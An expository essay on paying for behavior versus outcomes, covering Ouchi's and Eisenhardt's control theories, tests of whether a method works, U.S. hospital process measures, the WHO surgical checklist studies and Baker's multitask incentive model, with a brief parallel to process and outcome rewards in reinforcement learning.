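# Paying for Behavior or Paying for Outcomes: Ouchi, Eisenhardt and the Design of Rewards

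## Two theories of what to pay for

People who delegate work can pay for the way someone does it or for the result it produces. The owner of a shop can pay a salesperson by the hour and have a manager check that the salesperson greets customers, knows the stock and keeps the shelves in order. Or the owner can pay a share of each sale and leave the selling to the salesperson. The hourly wage makes sense only if the owner knows what good selling consists of and has someone there to check for it. A commission requires neither, but the owner must be able to count the sales each person makes, and the salesperson's income then depends partly on the weather and the economy. Since the 1960s, organization theorists and economists have tried to work out when each arrangement works better.

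Economists call the underlying situation an agency relationship, which Kathleen Eisenhardt's *Agency Theory* (1989) defines as one party, the principal, delegating work to another, the agent. The usual example is an employer and employee, but a client and a lawyer, or a buyer and a supplier, also have this relationship. It becomes a problem when the two want different things and the principal finds it hard or expensive to verify what the agent is doing. If they want the same thing, the agent will do the work properly without being watched.

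A behavior-based contract makes pay depend on what the agent does. The standard example is a wage for following set procedures under supervision. An outcome-based contract makes pay depend on the result, as a sales commission or a grant of stock options does. Many real contracts mix the two, so counting them requires a rule for the mixtures. *Control* (Eisenhardt, 1985), a study of pay in specialty shops, classified a plan as outcome-based if any part of the pay depended on results for which the employee was personally responsible, which included salary plus commission.

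### The parts division

The management scholar William Ouchi spent two years working with the parts distribution division of a large company, and his paper *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979) begins with a puzzle about its staffing. The purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers with only 22 people, 3 of them managers. The warehouse, which stored the items and filled customers' orders, employed about 1,400 people, about 150 of them managers. Judging the quality and price of 100,000 items looks like the harder job, so why did it take so few people?

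Ouchi's answer lies in how each group finds out whether the work is good. A purchasing officer sends a description of the part to three or four manufacturers and asks each for a price. When the quotes come in, the officer adds whatever he knows about each supplier's honesty and past performance, and orders from one of them. He never has to find out how the supplier makes the part or whether its factory runs efficiently, because competition among the bidders has already settled what a fair price is. His own supervisor has an easy time too: she can compare the decisions with the lowest cost available and does not need to follow the steps by which he reached them. (She does remind everyone, strictly, never to accept a gift from a supplier.)

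The foreman in the warehouse has nothing comparable to help him. He watches the pickers, who take items off the shelves, and the packers, and judges from their behavior who is doing the job well. At the end of the day he checks his impression against a record of each worker's output. During the day he asks people why they are doing something a particular way, moves them to other tasks, and occasionally confronts a troublemaker. Written rules set out the workers' tasks and the limits of the foreman's authority, and everybody knows them by heart.

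The argument depends mostly on the difference between a price and a rule. Buyers and sellers have already compared the alternatives in arriving at a price, so the person who uses it can skip that step. With a rule, such as a budget or a cost standard, no comparison has been made yet, so a manager must observe some performance, put a value on it, and compare that value with the rule. This takes staff time, and it takes more when the rule concerns quality rather than numbers.

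Ouchi explains why the warehouse doesn't use prices as well by imagining a manager who tries. The manager has to set a price for every task, though many of the tasks are unlike anything sold elsewhere. To know when a worker has finished a task properly, he has to write performance standards and appoint superiors to apply them. When a task needs a team, a superior also has to judge how much each member contributed. When a task becomes urgent, the manager must raise its price by the right amount, or too many or too few people will do it. He can't work out the right amount, so he gives the superiors the power to direct workers as needed, which turns his market into a hierarchy. Ouchi made the same point a year later with a steel mill. Its 10,000 workers could in principle deal with one another as independent contractors, but steelmaking is so integrated that nobody could say what each worker's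 contribution was worth.

The staffing figures support only part of Ouchi's argument. Moving goods takes many workers however a firm controls them, so much of the gap between 22 employees in purchasing and 1,400 in the warehouse probably has nothing to do with control. The share of managers is a fairer measure of supervision, and it is no lower in purchasing (3 of 22, about 14 percent) than in the warehouse (150 of 1,400, about 11 percent). Competitive bidding does reduce the number of buyers a firm needs. Purchasing handles roughly 4,500 items a year per employee, too many for anyone to investigate how each is made. Ouchi therefore has good grounds for saying that a firm would need far more people if it ignored the bids and evaluated every offer that way.

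The company uses bidding to buy parts and pays its suppliers an agreed price for what they deliver. But its director of purchasing hires purchasing officers on employment contracts, gives them orders and evaluates their work, rather than buying their services by auction. The same transaction therefore involves both an outcome-based contract with the supplier and a hierarchy over the purchasing officer.

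Ouchi calls the arrangement with suppliers a market and the arrangement in the warehouse a bureaucracy, and he adds a third form, the clan, with the foreman as his first example. A foreman's work is subtler than a picker's and much harder to cover with rules, so the warehouse manager promotes only workers who are already committed to the company's aims, and then has less need to watch them. A market requires prices and a shared norm that people punish cheats, but little other social agreement. A bureaucracy requires rules and workers who accept that a superior has the right to give orders and inspect. A clan requires shared values and traditions, which take years to acquire. Ouchi compares the market to a trout and the clan to a salmon, beautiful fish that need special conditions, and bureaucracy to a catfish, which is ugly and can live nearly anywhere.

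Ouchi (1980), in *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans*, argued that the choice among the three depends on how ambiguous an individual's performance is and how far the individual's goals diverge from the organization's. Markets work when performance is clear, even among people with quite different goals. Clans work when performance is ambiguous but goals agree. Bureaucracies fit the middle, where ambiguity and divergence are both moderately high.

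Markets and bureaucracies do not correspond exactly to the two kinds of contract. A buyer in a market pays for a result, so market contracts are outcome-based. But a bureaucracy's rules can prescribe procedures or quantities, and the warehouse foreman uses both when he watches the pickers and reads the record of what they have picked. Knowing that a firm is a bureaucracy is therefore not enough to determine what it should measure.

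### Ouchi's four cases

Later in the 1979 paper, Ouchi argues that anyone who wants to control an organization has to monitor its employees' behavior, the results of that behavior, or both. Whether a manager can use either one depends on two conditions. The first, which Ouchi calls knowledge of the transformation process, is how well the manager understands which actions produce the wanted result. The second is the ability to measure outputs. Combining the two conditions gives four cases, and Ouchi gives an example of each.

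| | Perfect knowledge of the transformation process | Imperfect knowledge of the transformation process |
|---|---|---|
| **High ability to measure outputs** | Measure behavior or output (Apollo program) | Measure output (women's boutique) |
| **Low ability to measure outputs** | Measure behavior (tin can plant) | Measure neither; rely on ritual and "clan" control (research laboratory) |

In Ouchi's example of a tin can plant, the production process is fully understood. If a supervisor sees the workers and machines follow every prescribed step, the plant must be producing proper cans, whether or not anyone inspects them. The example shows the value of knowing the process, but it is a weaker example of output that is hard to measure, the row in which Ouchi placed it, because a tin can is not difficult to inspect. His reasoning makes inspecting the output unnecessary, not impossible. A principal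 has to rely on behavior only when the result comes late, is hidden or is produced by many people together.

The high-fashion boutique is the opposite case. Ouchi says that what makes a dress buyer successful is beyond our understanding, so no set of rules could guarantee success. But the shop can measure each buyer's average markdown on dresses that fail to sell at full price, inventory turnover, sales volume and profit margin, and it can hold buyers to those figures. Ouchi expects a superior to read the figures and also to order corrections in the buyer's decisions, which is slightly at odds with his premise. A superior who does not know what good buying consists of can see that markdowns are too high and can perhaps tell the buyer to order less, but she cannot say which dresses to leave out.

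The Apollo moon program meets both conditions. Ouchi assumes that engineers could specify every step needed to put a manned capsule on the moon and bring it back, so behavior control was possible. The result was also very easy to measure, because the capsule would either make the round trip or not. Ouchi says that when both kinds of control are available, the cheaper one should be used. The program had hundreds of ground controllers monitoring every step, even though a naive comparison would favor paying for the result, since checking whether the capsule has returned costs almost nothing.

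The explanation is that the cost of output control includes the failures that happen before the output is known. A perfectly accurate measure of the result arrives at the end of the flight, when it can no longer save the capsule. Ouchi says only that the cost of one failure is prohibitive, but the reasoning is easy to write out. Let *L* be the loss from a failed mission, *p* the chance of failure if everyone waits for the result, *q* the lower chance of failure when controllers watch each step and can intervene, and *M* the cost of the controllers. Watching is worth it whenever

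(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *M*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that watching cuts the chance of failure from 10 percent to 4 percent and that a failure costs $5 billion. The controllers are then worth up to $300 million a flight, however accurately the outcome can be measured. A large bonus for a safe return would not have replaced them, because the astronauts and engineers already had every reason to want a safe return. They needed someone to catch mistakes in time. If *L* is small, as it is when a failed attempt wastes a few minutes and harms no one, the same inequality usually favors waiting for the result. Ouchi's Apollo case therefore depends on the loss from failure being large and on the monitors being able to step in. A supervisor who could only record errors for the payroll office would bring *q* below *p* only if the prospect of lost pay made people more careful.

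That leaves the research laboratory of a very large corporation. Its managers cannot write down the behavior that leads to a scientific breakthrough. They can eventually measure a discovery's success, but that may take ten, twenty or fifty years, too late to help them decide whom to encourage now. Ouchi thinks an organization has to fall back on the clan here, choosing people whose long schooling has already given them the right values and keeping up rituals such as seminars and publication in learned journals.

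The idea that the form of control depends on what managers know about the task predates Ouchi. Eisenhardt traces it to James D. Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967) and describes Ouchi's table as a formulation of Thompson's link between task and control. Ouchi cites Thompson for a general view of control as a process of testing, measuring and feedback, but does not credit him where he presents the table. Barbini and Masino (2017), introducing the collection *J.D. Thompson's Organizations in Action 50th Anniversary*, recall a complaint from the Italian edition of Thompson's book that successful theories of the 1970s and 1980s drew on Thompson mostly without acknowledgment.

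In Ouchi's table, organizations judge by rule-following when they know what works, but Thompson expects them to use that measure when they don't. According to the list of the book's claims in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019), he expects organizations to judge each unit by its efficiency where the surroundings are stable and people believe they know cause and effect reasonably well. Where that knowledge is incomplete, he expects them to judge a unit by how it fits in with the rest of the organization. Depending on how the units coordinate, this can mean the confidence that other units express in it, whether it fills its quota, or whether it keeps to the rules.

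Thompson and Ouchi conflict less than they seem to, because Thompson's rules keep units from getting in each other's way, and nobody has to believe that following them produces the best result. Thompson is also describing what organizations tend to do, while Ouchi is advising on design. But the contrast is a useful warning against using Ouchi's table to infer what an organization knows from how it controls people. A detailed procedure, with people to enforce it, is poor evidence that whoever wrote it knows the right method.

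In 1985 Eisenhardt joined Ouchi's table to agency theory, the branch of economics that studies contracts between principals and agents. She relabeled his first condition task programmability, the degree to which the principal can specify the right behavior in advance (whether that is the same as knowing what works is open to dispute). Ouchi asks whether a manager can measure behavior or results, while Eisenhardt asks what measuring each would cost, including side effects such as higher staff turnover. She also makes the reward explicit. Ouchi's managers measure and evaluate, but a contract also fixes what follows from the evaluation, such as a bonus if the return on investment passes a target. For Ouchi, how much a manager can see depends on the task. For Eisenhardt, a principal who cannot observe the agent can buy an information system, which may be a budget, a monthly report or another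 layer of managers. Finally, she adds risk. Competitors, government policy and the weather all affect results, and she calls this variation outcome uncertainty. An agent on an outcome-based contract bears the risk and will typically want extra pay for doing so. If results did not vary for reasons outside the agent's control, or if agents did not mind the risk, the choice would depend on whether behavior or results were cheaper to measure, which is close to Ouchi's position.

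People who train computer programs by reinforcement learning face the same choice. The program attempts a task many times and adjusts itself to earn a higher score from a rule called the reward function. The step-by-step record of one attempt is called a trajectory. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct. A process reward depends on the intermediate steps or the method, and might score each line of the working. A process reward requires the designer to know which steps are right and be able to check them, while an outcome reward requires a way to measure the result.

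## Checking whether the right method is known

Before paying for behavior, a principal needs to know whether she can write down in advance what the agent should do, whether she can find out if the agent did it, and whether doing it produces the result she wants. Writers on control often combine these into one condition, such as whether people understand the task, but a method can pass two of these tests and fail the other.

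A hospital can write an exact rule about washing hands before touching a patient, and following it prevents infections, but nobody watches every room to see who does. A sales manager may recognize a good conversation with a customer when she overhears one but be unable to write down what made it good. Doctors once bled feverish patients, a procedure that was easy to describe and observe but mostly did harm. Of these problems, a useless or harmful procedure is the hardest to notice from inside an organization, because the records show full compliance.

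### What Ouchi and Eisenhardt each require

Ouchi cares most about whether the method works, which is why the supervisor in his tin can plant need not look at the cans. The owner of his fashion boutique can see what her buyers do, since every order leaves an invoice. She could write a rule, such as never spending more than a fifth of the budget with one designer, and check the invoices to see whether the buyers followed it. But she has no reason to think that the rule sells dresses. Ouchi applies the same standard to bureaucracies in general, saying that the personnel department has to know which rules will produce the performance the organization wants.

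Eisenhardt treats task programmability as another name for Ouchi's condition, but she uses it differently. She argues that when a principal can program a task, the program specifies the right behavior, which makes the behavior easy to measure and gives the principal more complete information about what the agent did. Her first hypothesis is therefore that behavior-based control becomes more likely as programmability rises. This argument would hold even if the program were a bad one. Her measures of programmability in the specialty shops, such as how much service customers received, also provide little evidence about whether the prescribed way of selling produces more sales.

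The difference comes from agency theory, which assumes the principal already knows what she wants to buy. Eisenhardt writes that a behavior-based contract is best when the principal can see the agent's behavior, because behavior is the commodity she is purchasing. This holds when the principal knows what the behavior will achieve, but she can be wrong about that.

Merging the questions can be defended, because people mostly write detailed procedures for work they have done many times, and they tend to keep the procedures that worked. Eisenhardt's example of a programmed job is running a plant that makes a single, simple, mature product. The makers of a mature product have probably dropped most of the procedures that spoil it, so a detailed manual in such a plant is decent evidence that the method works.

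A manual is much weaker evidence that the right method is known when somebody wrote it for another purpose, such as satisfying a regulator or making the staff easier to supervise. Eisenhardt recommends something close to the second purpose as one strategy for control, namely designing a job so simple and routine that a manager can easily observe it. A call center does this when it replaces open conversation with a script. Supervisors can then specify the work and check it from recordings, but they have not learned whether the script solves callers' problems as well as the conversations did.

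### When nobody knows what effort produces

Nilakant and Rao (1994), in *Agency Theory and Uncertainty in Organizations*, make a similar objection to agency theory as a whole. Agency theorists explain uncertain results by moral hazard (the agent may not do what he agreed to do), adverse selection (he may lack the ability he claimed to have) and the state of nature (luck). Nilakant and Rao say this leaves out two other sources of uncertainty. People may not know how effort leads to results, and they may not agree on what counts as effort or as a result. In their view, these omissions strictly limit the range of organizations the theory applies to. They also complain that its models stress the amount of effort an agent makes at the expense of the kind, and neglect work that helps other people do theirs.

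Suppose a salesperson follows the shop's script all month and sells very little. The owner will hire a supervisor if she suspects laziness, hire a different salesperson if she suspects a lack of talent, and wait if she blames a slow season. If the script itself is putting customers off, all three responses cost her money without raising sales.

Because the theory leaves out ignorance of the method, it can also recommend the opposite of what an owner should do. Eisenhardt's fourth hypothesis is that greater outcome uncertainty makes behavior-based control more likely, because agents want extra pay for bearing risk. This makes sense when the weather or a competitor causes the variation. But results also vary when no one knows what works, and the two kinds of variation look alike in a table of monthly sales. If no one knows what works and the owner pays a wage for following a procedure, she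 relieves the salesperson of risk but commits the shop to a procedure that nobody has reason to trust. She should find out why results vary before using the variation as a reason to pay for behavior.

Economists can build this kind of ignorance into a principal-agent model. The principal would still need to estimate how likely the method is to work, so somebody has to test it.

It also matters who knows the method. Eisenhardt treats programmability as a property of the task, so selling cameras is either programmable or not. Kirsch (1996), in *The Management of Complex Tasks in Organizations*, argues that this leaves the theory incomplete for complex work that is never quite the same twice, and that knowledge of the task is a key factor in which type of control is used. A software developer may know how to build a payroll system when the executive who commissioned it does not.

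Kirsch surveyed 96 participants in 32 projects to develop information systems. She found that the amount of behavior control depended on the combination of how closely people monitored behavior and how much the project's sponsor knew about systems development. Outcome control depended on monitoring and on whether the project had measurable outcomes. Self-control, in which people manage their own work, depended on measurable outcomes and on the sponsor's knowledge. She found no relationship between any of these conditions and clan control.

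The result for behavior control fits the idea that watching a programmer is useful mainly to someone who can tell good programming from bad. The survey is evidence of how sponsors choose, but it cannot establish that they chose well. A sponsor's familiarity with the field also does not prove that the field's usual practices produce good systems. An executive who knows a mistaken method well may enforce it more confidently than one who knows little about the field.

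### Testing a method

A principal can test whether her method works. Before she looks at any results, she should write the method as rules that a stranger could check. For example, she might replace "Attend to the customer's needs," which is too vague to check, with "Ask what the item is for before showing one." If she writes the rules after seeing the results, she will be tempted to find a missed step in every job that failed and to overlook the same missed step in jobs that succeeded. Two people who check the same jobs without knowing how they turned out should mostly agree about who followed the method. Where they disagree, the rule needs rewriting.

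She can then compare how often people succeed when they follow the method and when they don't. A high success rate among those who follow it is weak evidence by itself, because the jobs may be easy. The comparison can also mislead, since careful workers may be more likely both to follow rules and to succeed for other reasons. If she can choose at random which jobs use the method, she removes that problem.

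Before a principal starts enforcing a method, she should look at who departs from it and in what circumstances, because afterwards few people will depart from it. In Ouchi's tin can plant, following the steps only has to be enough to produce good cans, and some other process might make them equally well. But a principal who pays for one method discourages all the others. If some people do as well or better when they ignore the method, she stands to lose what they would have produced. Ouchi also says that where people understand cause and effect poorly, an organization gains from tolerating wide differences in how people work, since this encourages experiment.

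Then she should repeat the comparison in another shop, with different workers and customers. A way of selling may succeed in one shop because of conditions particular to that shop.

Finally, she has to test again once she has started to reward compliance. The reward gives people a reason to satisfy the rules with as little effort as they can, and some will follow the letter of a rule but not its purpose. It also draws in people who would never have followed the method on their own. If compliance rises and the success rate does not, one explanation is that good workers had been more likely to follow the method, but the method itself had contributed little to their success.

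A hypothetical boiler-repair firm writes down its method and sorts its last 200 jobs by whether the mechanic followed it.

| | Jobs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the method | 120 | 108 | 90% |
| Departed from the method | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| Departures by experts | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Departures by novices | 60 | 41 | 68% |

The evidence for the method is strong for novices. They succeeded in 68 percent of the jobs in which they departed from it, while people who followed it succeeded in 90 percent. The comparison is a little unfair, because experts probably did some of the 120 jobs that followed the method and may have raised the success rate. But even if the experts never failed when they followed the method, they would need to have done about 82 of those 120 jobs for the novices' success rate with it to be as low as 68 percent.

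For experts, the figures do not show that departing from the method works better. Experts who departed from it succeeded 19 times in 20, which is better than 90 percent, but a mechanic whose true success rate was 90 percent would do at least that well about 39 percent of the time by luck. The firm also has no evidence that experts do worse by departing, so it has no good reason to penalize them for it. It most needs to know the success rate of experts who followed the method, which the table does not give.

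Experts also choose when to depart from the method, and a skilled mechanic may do so only on the boilers it doesn't suit. The 95 percent is therefore a rate for departures that experts thought wise, and it doesn't show that they should depart more often. On these figures the firm could reasonably pay novices for following the method and leave experts free to use their judgment until it has more than 20 cases. It should also keep checking the boilers, even when a foreman has watched the whole repair, because 12 of the 120 jobs failed although the mechanic followed every step.

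### Hospital process measures

American hospitals provide a real, large-scale test of the same kind. Since 2004 nearly all acute care hospitals have reported how often they carry out certain recommended steps. The federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65, publishes the figures on its Hospital Compare website. Hospitals had to take part to receive their full annual payment increase from the agency. *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care* (Werner, Bradlow and Asch, 2008) lists the ten steps in the first set. Five steps, including giving aspirin on arrival, are for heart attacks, two are for heart failure and three are for pneumonia.

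These are good rules. Clinical studies support them, and a hospital can specify them exactly and check its records to see whether staff followed them. Werner and Bradlow (2006), in *Relationship between Medicare's Hospital Compare Performance Measures and Mortality Rates*, asked whether fewer patients die at hospitals that follow the rules more often. They compared 3,657 hospitals' scores for 2004 with their death rates among Medicare patients, adjusted for how sick the patients were.

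For heart attacks, the 30-day death rate was 0.6 percentage points lower at hospitals scoring at the 75th percentile than at those scoring at the 25th, or 6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. After a year the difference was 1.2 points. For heart failure, the difference was 0.1 points for deaths in the hospital and 0.2 points after a year, and the one-year difference could easily have been due to chance. For pneumonia, the differences ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 points. Werner and Bradlow concluded that the measures predict only small differences in mortality and called for measures more closely linked to patients' outcomes.

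In follow-up work, Werner, Bradlow and Asch used clinical studies to calculate how much the measured treatments alone should affect death rates. For most of the heart attack measures, the observed difference in one-year death rates between high- and low-scoring hospitals was three times as large. Giving aspirin therefore seems to go along with other things that good hospitals do and that nobody was measuring. If payment leads a weaker hospital to give more aspirin and change nothing else, the hospital should expect to close only about a third of the gap in death rates between it and a better one.

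Other researchers read similar data more favorably. The Commonwealth Fund's *The Inverse Relationship Between Mortality Rates and Performance* (2007) describes a study by Ashish Jha and others at Harvard, in which high performance on the measures went with 7 to 15 percent lower odds of death for each of the three conditions. Patient Care's *Hospitals Doing Care Right Reduce Death Rates* reports that the study had pneumonia data from 3,272 hospitals, and that the researchers estimated about 2,200 fewer patients would die if the poorest performers used every recommended treatment.

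The two sets of findings are closer than they seem, because one is in percentage points and the other in odds. If a condition kills, say, 15 percent of patients, then 7 percent lower odds of death would reduce that to about 14.1 percent, and 15 percent lower odds to about 13 percent. That is a drop of one or two percentage points, somewhat larger than most of Werner and Bradlow's figures but of the same order. The estimate of 2,200 deaths also assumes that the treatments cause the whole difference, which the follow-up study gives reason to doubt.

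The risk adjustment is another weak point. VA HSR&D, the health research service of the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs, notes that Werner and Bradlow used administrative data to adjust for how sick patients were, and that these data may under-report patients' other illnesses. This could bias the result in either direction, depending on which hospitals treat the sicker patients.

Each of the ten rules, including the one on aspirin, may well be sound, but a hospital that follows all of them still knows only a small part of what keeps its patients alive. Checking a pneumonia patient's vaccination status, for example, is sensible but can do little about the pneumonia he already has. Ouchi's condition requires knowledge of the whole process, from the first step to the finished can. A principal who pays for ten sound steps gets those steps, but should expect them to have only a small effect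 on survival.

The nearest thing to a second test came when hospitals had to publish their scores. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, a systematic review of research from 2000 to 2020, summarizes a 2010 before-and-after study by Werner and others. Average scores rose by 3.3 percentage points for heart attack, 7.6 for heart failure and 8.8 for pneumonia. Deaths from heart attack fell by 0.6 points, while deaths from heart failure hardly changed. The review reports no effect on deaths from pneumonia, although the range it gives for the 0.2-point change excludes zero. The survival gains were therefore less convincing for the two conditions whose scores improved most.

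The fall in heart attack deaths is encouraging for people who favor the measures, but deaths in American hospitals were also falling in those years for conditions outside the program, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the program's effect from this wider decline. The same review includes a randomized trial of hospital report cards in Ontario that found the reverse pattern. Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack were 2.5 points lower with the report cards, but the score for heart attack care barely differed. The difference in deaths is only just statistically significant. If it is real, the hospitals improved by doing something the score did not include.

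People can sometimes satisfy a rule without following the method it is meant to enforce. The Commission on Cancer, which sets standards for American cancer hospitals, measures whether patients with a certain stage of lung cancer avoid surgery as their first treatment, so that they have chemotherapy first. *Hospital-level compliance with the Commission on Cancer's quality of care measures* found that patients whose treatment complied with this rule had markedly worse survival, partly because the rule also counted patients who received no treatment as compliant. These untreated patients made up 16.4 percent of everyone to whom the rule applied. For six of the other seven measures, patients whose treatment complied had better survival, although this did not reliably translate into better results for the hospital.

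### The surgical checklist

The surgical safety checklist is a clearer example of what can happen between a successful trial and a mandate. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. For instance, staff confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and count the sponges and instruments at the end.

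Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 percent to 0.8 percent, and the rate of serious complications from 11 percent to 7 percent. The share of operations in which teams carried out all six of the basic safety steps the researchers tracked rose from 34 percent to 57 percent.

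That is a very large effect for a checklist. The study had no control group, so some of the effect could have come from other improvements in the same months, or from staff knowing that researchers were studying them. Still, many health authorities thought the evidence was good enough to act on. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required the province's hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and the hospitals reported using one in nearly every operation.

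*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each adopted a checklist. The study covered 109,341 operations before adoption and 106,370 after, far more than the pilot. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 percent to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 percent to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant.

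Lucian Leape, a surgeon and pioneer of patient safety research, replied in an editorial, *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), that the result was probably disappointing because many teams had not really used the checklist. Ticking a box helps the patient only if the team does what the item calls for, and a hospital that has to report high compliance will find a way to report it. He added that changing how surgical teams work takes training and time. Other defenders of the checklist, including Atul Gawande, who helped develop and pilot it, objected that three months was too short and that the study was too small to detect a modest benefit.

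The objection about size is partly right. In Ontario the odds of death after the checklist were 0.91 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. Deaths could have fallen by as much as a fifth, which would matter a great deal across a province. But the pilot's figures imply that the odds roughly halved, and the Ontario interval excludes a drop that large. Part of the difference may be unrelated to how teams used the checklist. Ontario's death rate before the checklist was already lower than the pilot hospitals' rate after it, so there was less to gain.

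Leape's explanation is about whether anyone can observe the method. A ministry can count completed forms but not how often a nurse speaks up about a missing antibiotic. If he is right, the checklist works when teams use it seriously, and Ontario was rewarding the paperwork. A hospital director who trains her surgical teams and watches them operate could then have good reason to require the checklist, while a ministry that relies on hospitals' reports would not.

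His explanation needs its own test, however. If someone attributes every failure to poor use, and judges use by whether patients did better, no evidence can count against the checklist. A ministry could test the explanation by sending independent observers to a sample of operations. Before anyone knew how the patient would fare, the observers would record whether the team actually stopped and talked through each item. The ministry could then compare patients' results between the operations where the team did this and those where it did not.

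## Checking whether the result can be measured

A principal who does not know the right method can still pay for the result if she can measure it. The simplest form of agency theory assumes that she can. Eisenhardt drops this assumption and proposes that outcome-based contracts become more attractive as results become easier to measure. She writes that a result may be hard to measure because the task takes a long time, several people do it together, or it produces what she calls soft outcomes.

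Each reason suggests something to check before signing a contract. If the outcome is soft, can the principal state what she wants precisely enough to measure it? If the task is long, will the result arrive in time to be useful? If a team does the work, can she credit the result to this agent? A result that passes these tests can still be a bad thing to pay for, so she also has to check whether the measure tracks what she values and whether the agent can raise it without doing the work.

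### Stating, timing and crediting the result

Good legal advice and a well-taught lesson are soft outcomes. A principal can find out how soft an outcome is by giving two people the same 50 finished jobs and asking them to score each one without conferring. If they often disagree, an agent's pay will depend on who does the scoring. The principal may then be tempted to count something easier, such as the number of clients a lawyer sees. The scorers will agree on that number, but it doesn't measure the quality of the advice. Ouchi repeats a common observation that no accounting figure fully captures how well a department performs, because much of its performance can't be measured.

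How soon a principal needs a result depends on what she will use it for. If she needs it only to set pay, she can often hold back some of the money until the result is known. Construction clients commonly keep a few percent of the builder's price until the building has stood for some months without defects. This doesn't help a principal who has to decide now whether to keep an agent or correct him, which is the difficulty in Ouchi's example of a research laboratory. She needs an early indicator and evidence that it predicts the later result.

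Ouchi illustrates the problem of assigning credit with a general hospital, where teamwork is common and it is almost impossible to evaluate one person's contribution precisely. A hospital could pay a team for its joint result, but if ten people split a bonus equally, each receives only a tenth of the bonus that his own extra effort earns. Teams can also have an advantage, according to Corts (2007). If a firm makes one worker responsible for both selling and customer care and pays him on sales alone, it cannot change how he divides his effort between the two. Making a team responsible gives the manager more measures to use, although workers who dislike risk and doubt their colleagues' ability or motivation may prefer individual responsibility.

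Even when an agent works alone, it can be hard to tell how much of the result is due to him. A salesperson in a shop beside a busy railway station will sell a lot without trying. The owner wants to pay for what the salesperson adds, which is his sales minus the sales an ordinary replacement would have made. She can count his sales, but she has to estimate the replacement's by comparing similar shops or, better, by assigning people to shops at random.

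### When the measure and the value diverge

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, extended agency theory to agents who have several tasks, or one task with several dimensions. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) used a multitask model to describe a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Distortion is a problem even if the agent doesn't mind bearing risk.

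Suppose a salesperson in a camera shop can spend effort *a*₁ on advising customers about which camera suits them and effort *a*₂ on pressing them to buy accessories. The owner cares about long-run profit, which rises by 3 for each unit of advice and by 1 for each unit of pressing. In Baker's notation, this value is *f*·*a* = 3*a*₁ + *a*₂, with *f* = (3, 1). The owner can't measure long-run profit in time to base pay on it, so she pays a bonus on this month's sales, which rise by 1 for each unit of advice and by 3 for each unit of pressing. This measure is *g*·*a*, with *g* = (1, 3). The burden of effort on the salesperson is ½(*a*₁² + *a*₂²), so each extra unit of an activity is more tiring than the last.

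If the owner pays a bonus at rate *b*, the salesperson chooses his efforts to maximize

*b*(*a*₁ + 3*a*₂) − ½(*a*₁² + *a*₂²).

He increases each activity until the cost to him of one more unit equals the pay it brings, which happens at *a*₁ = *b* for advising and *a*₂ = 3*b* for pressing. The owner can make him work harder by raising *b*, but he will do three times as much pressing as advising whatever rate she chooses.

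The owner and the salesperson divide the surplus, which is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort. The cost matters to the owner too, because she must pay the salesperson enough to make the job worth taking. The value is 6*b* and the cost is 5*b*², so the surplus is 6*b* − 5*b*², which is largest when *b* is 0.6.

| Bonus rate | Advice | Pressing | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
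| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Owner chooses the efforts herself | 3.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The best bonus on this measure produces a surplus of 1.8 out of a possible 5, or 36 percent. This share is the square of the cosine of the angle between *f* and *g*, drawn as arrows. The cosine is *f*·*g* divided by the product of the arrows' lengths, here 6 ÷ (√10 × √10) = 0.6. The best bonus captures the whole surplus when the cosine is 1, because the measure then responds to every activity in proportion to its value, and none of it when the cosine is 0. At 0.6, the bonus gets the salesperson to work, but so much of the work is of the wrong kind that nearly two-thirds of the possible gain is lost.

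The best bonus rate is also 0.6 here, but only because the two arrows are equally long. If the owner recorded sales in units half as large, *g* would double and the best rate would fall to 0.3, but the surplus would stay at 1.8.

An owner who looks only at results could easily set the bonus too high. When she raises the bonus rate from 0.6 to 1.0, sales rise from 6 to 10 and the value of the work rises from 3.6 to 6. But the salesperson's effort now costs 5 instead of 1.8, and she has to cover this in his pay.

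The model may still overstate the value of the bonus. In the model, a salesperson without a bonus does nothing, so a weak bonus always helps as long as the cosine is positive. Real salespeople give some good advice out of pride or interest in cameras. If pressing customers takes time away from that advice, a bonus can leave the owner worse off than a plain wage.

A second measure can help if it responds differently to the two activities. Suppose the owner also has a measure, perhaps a customer score taken a few months later, that rises by 1 for each unit of advice and doesn't change with pressing. If she pays a rate of 1/3 on sales and 8/3 on the new measure, the salesperson chooses 3 units of advice and 1 of pressing, and the surplus reaches its maximum of 5. In practice customer scores are noisy, so a large bonus based on them exposes the salesperson to a lot of risk.

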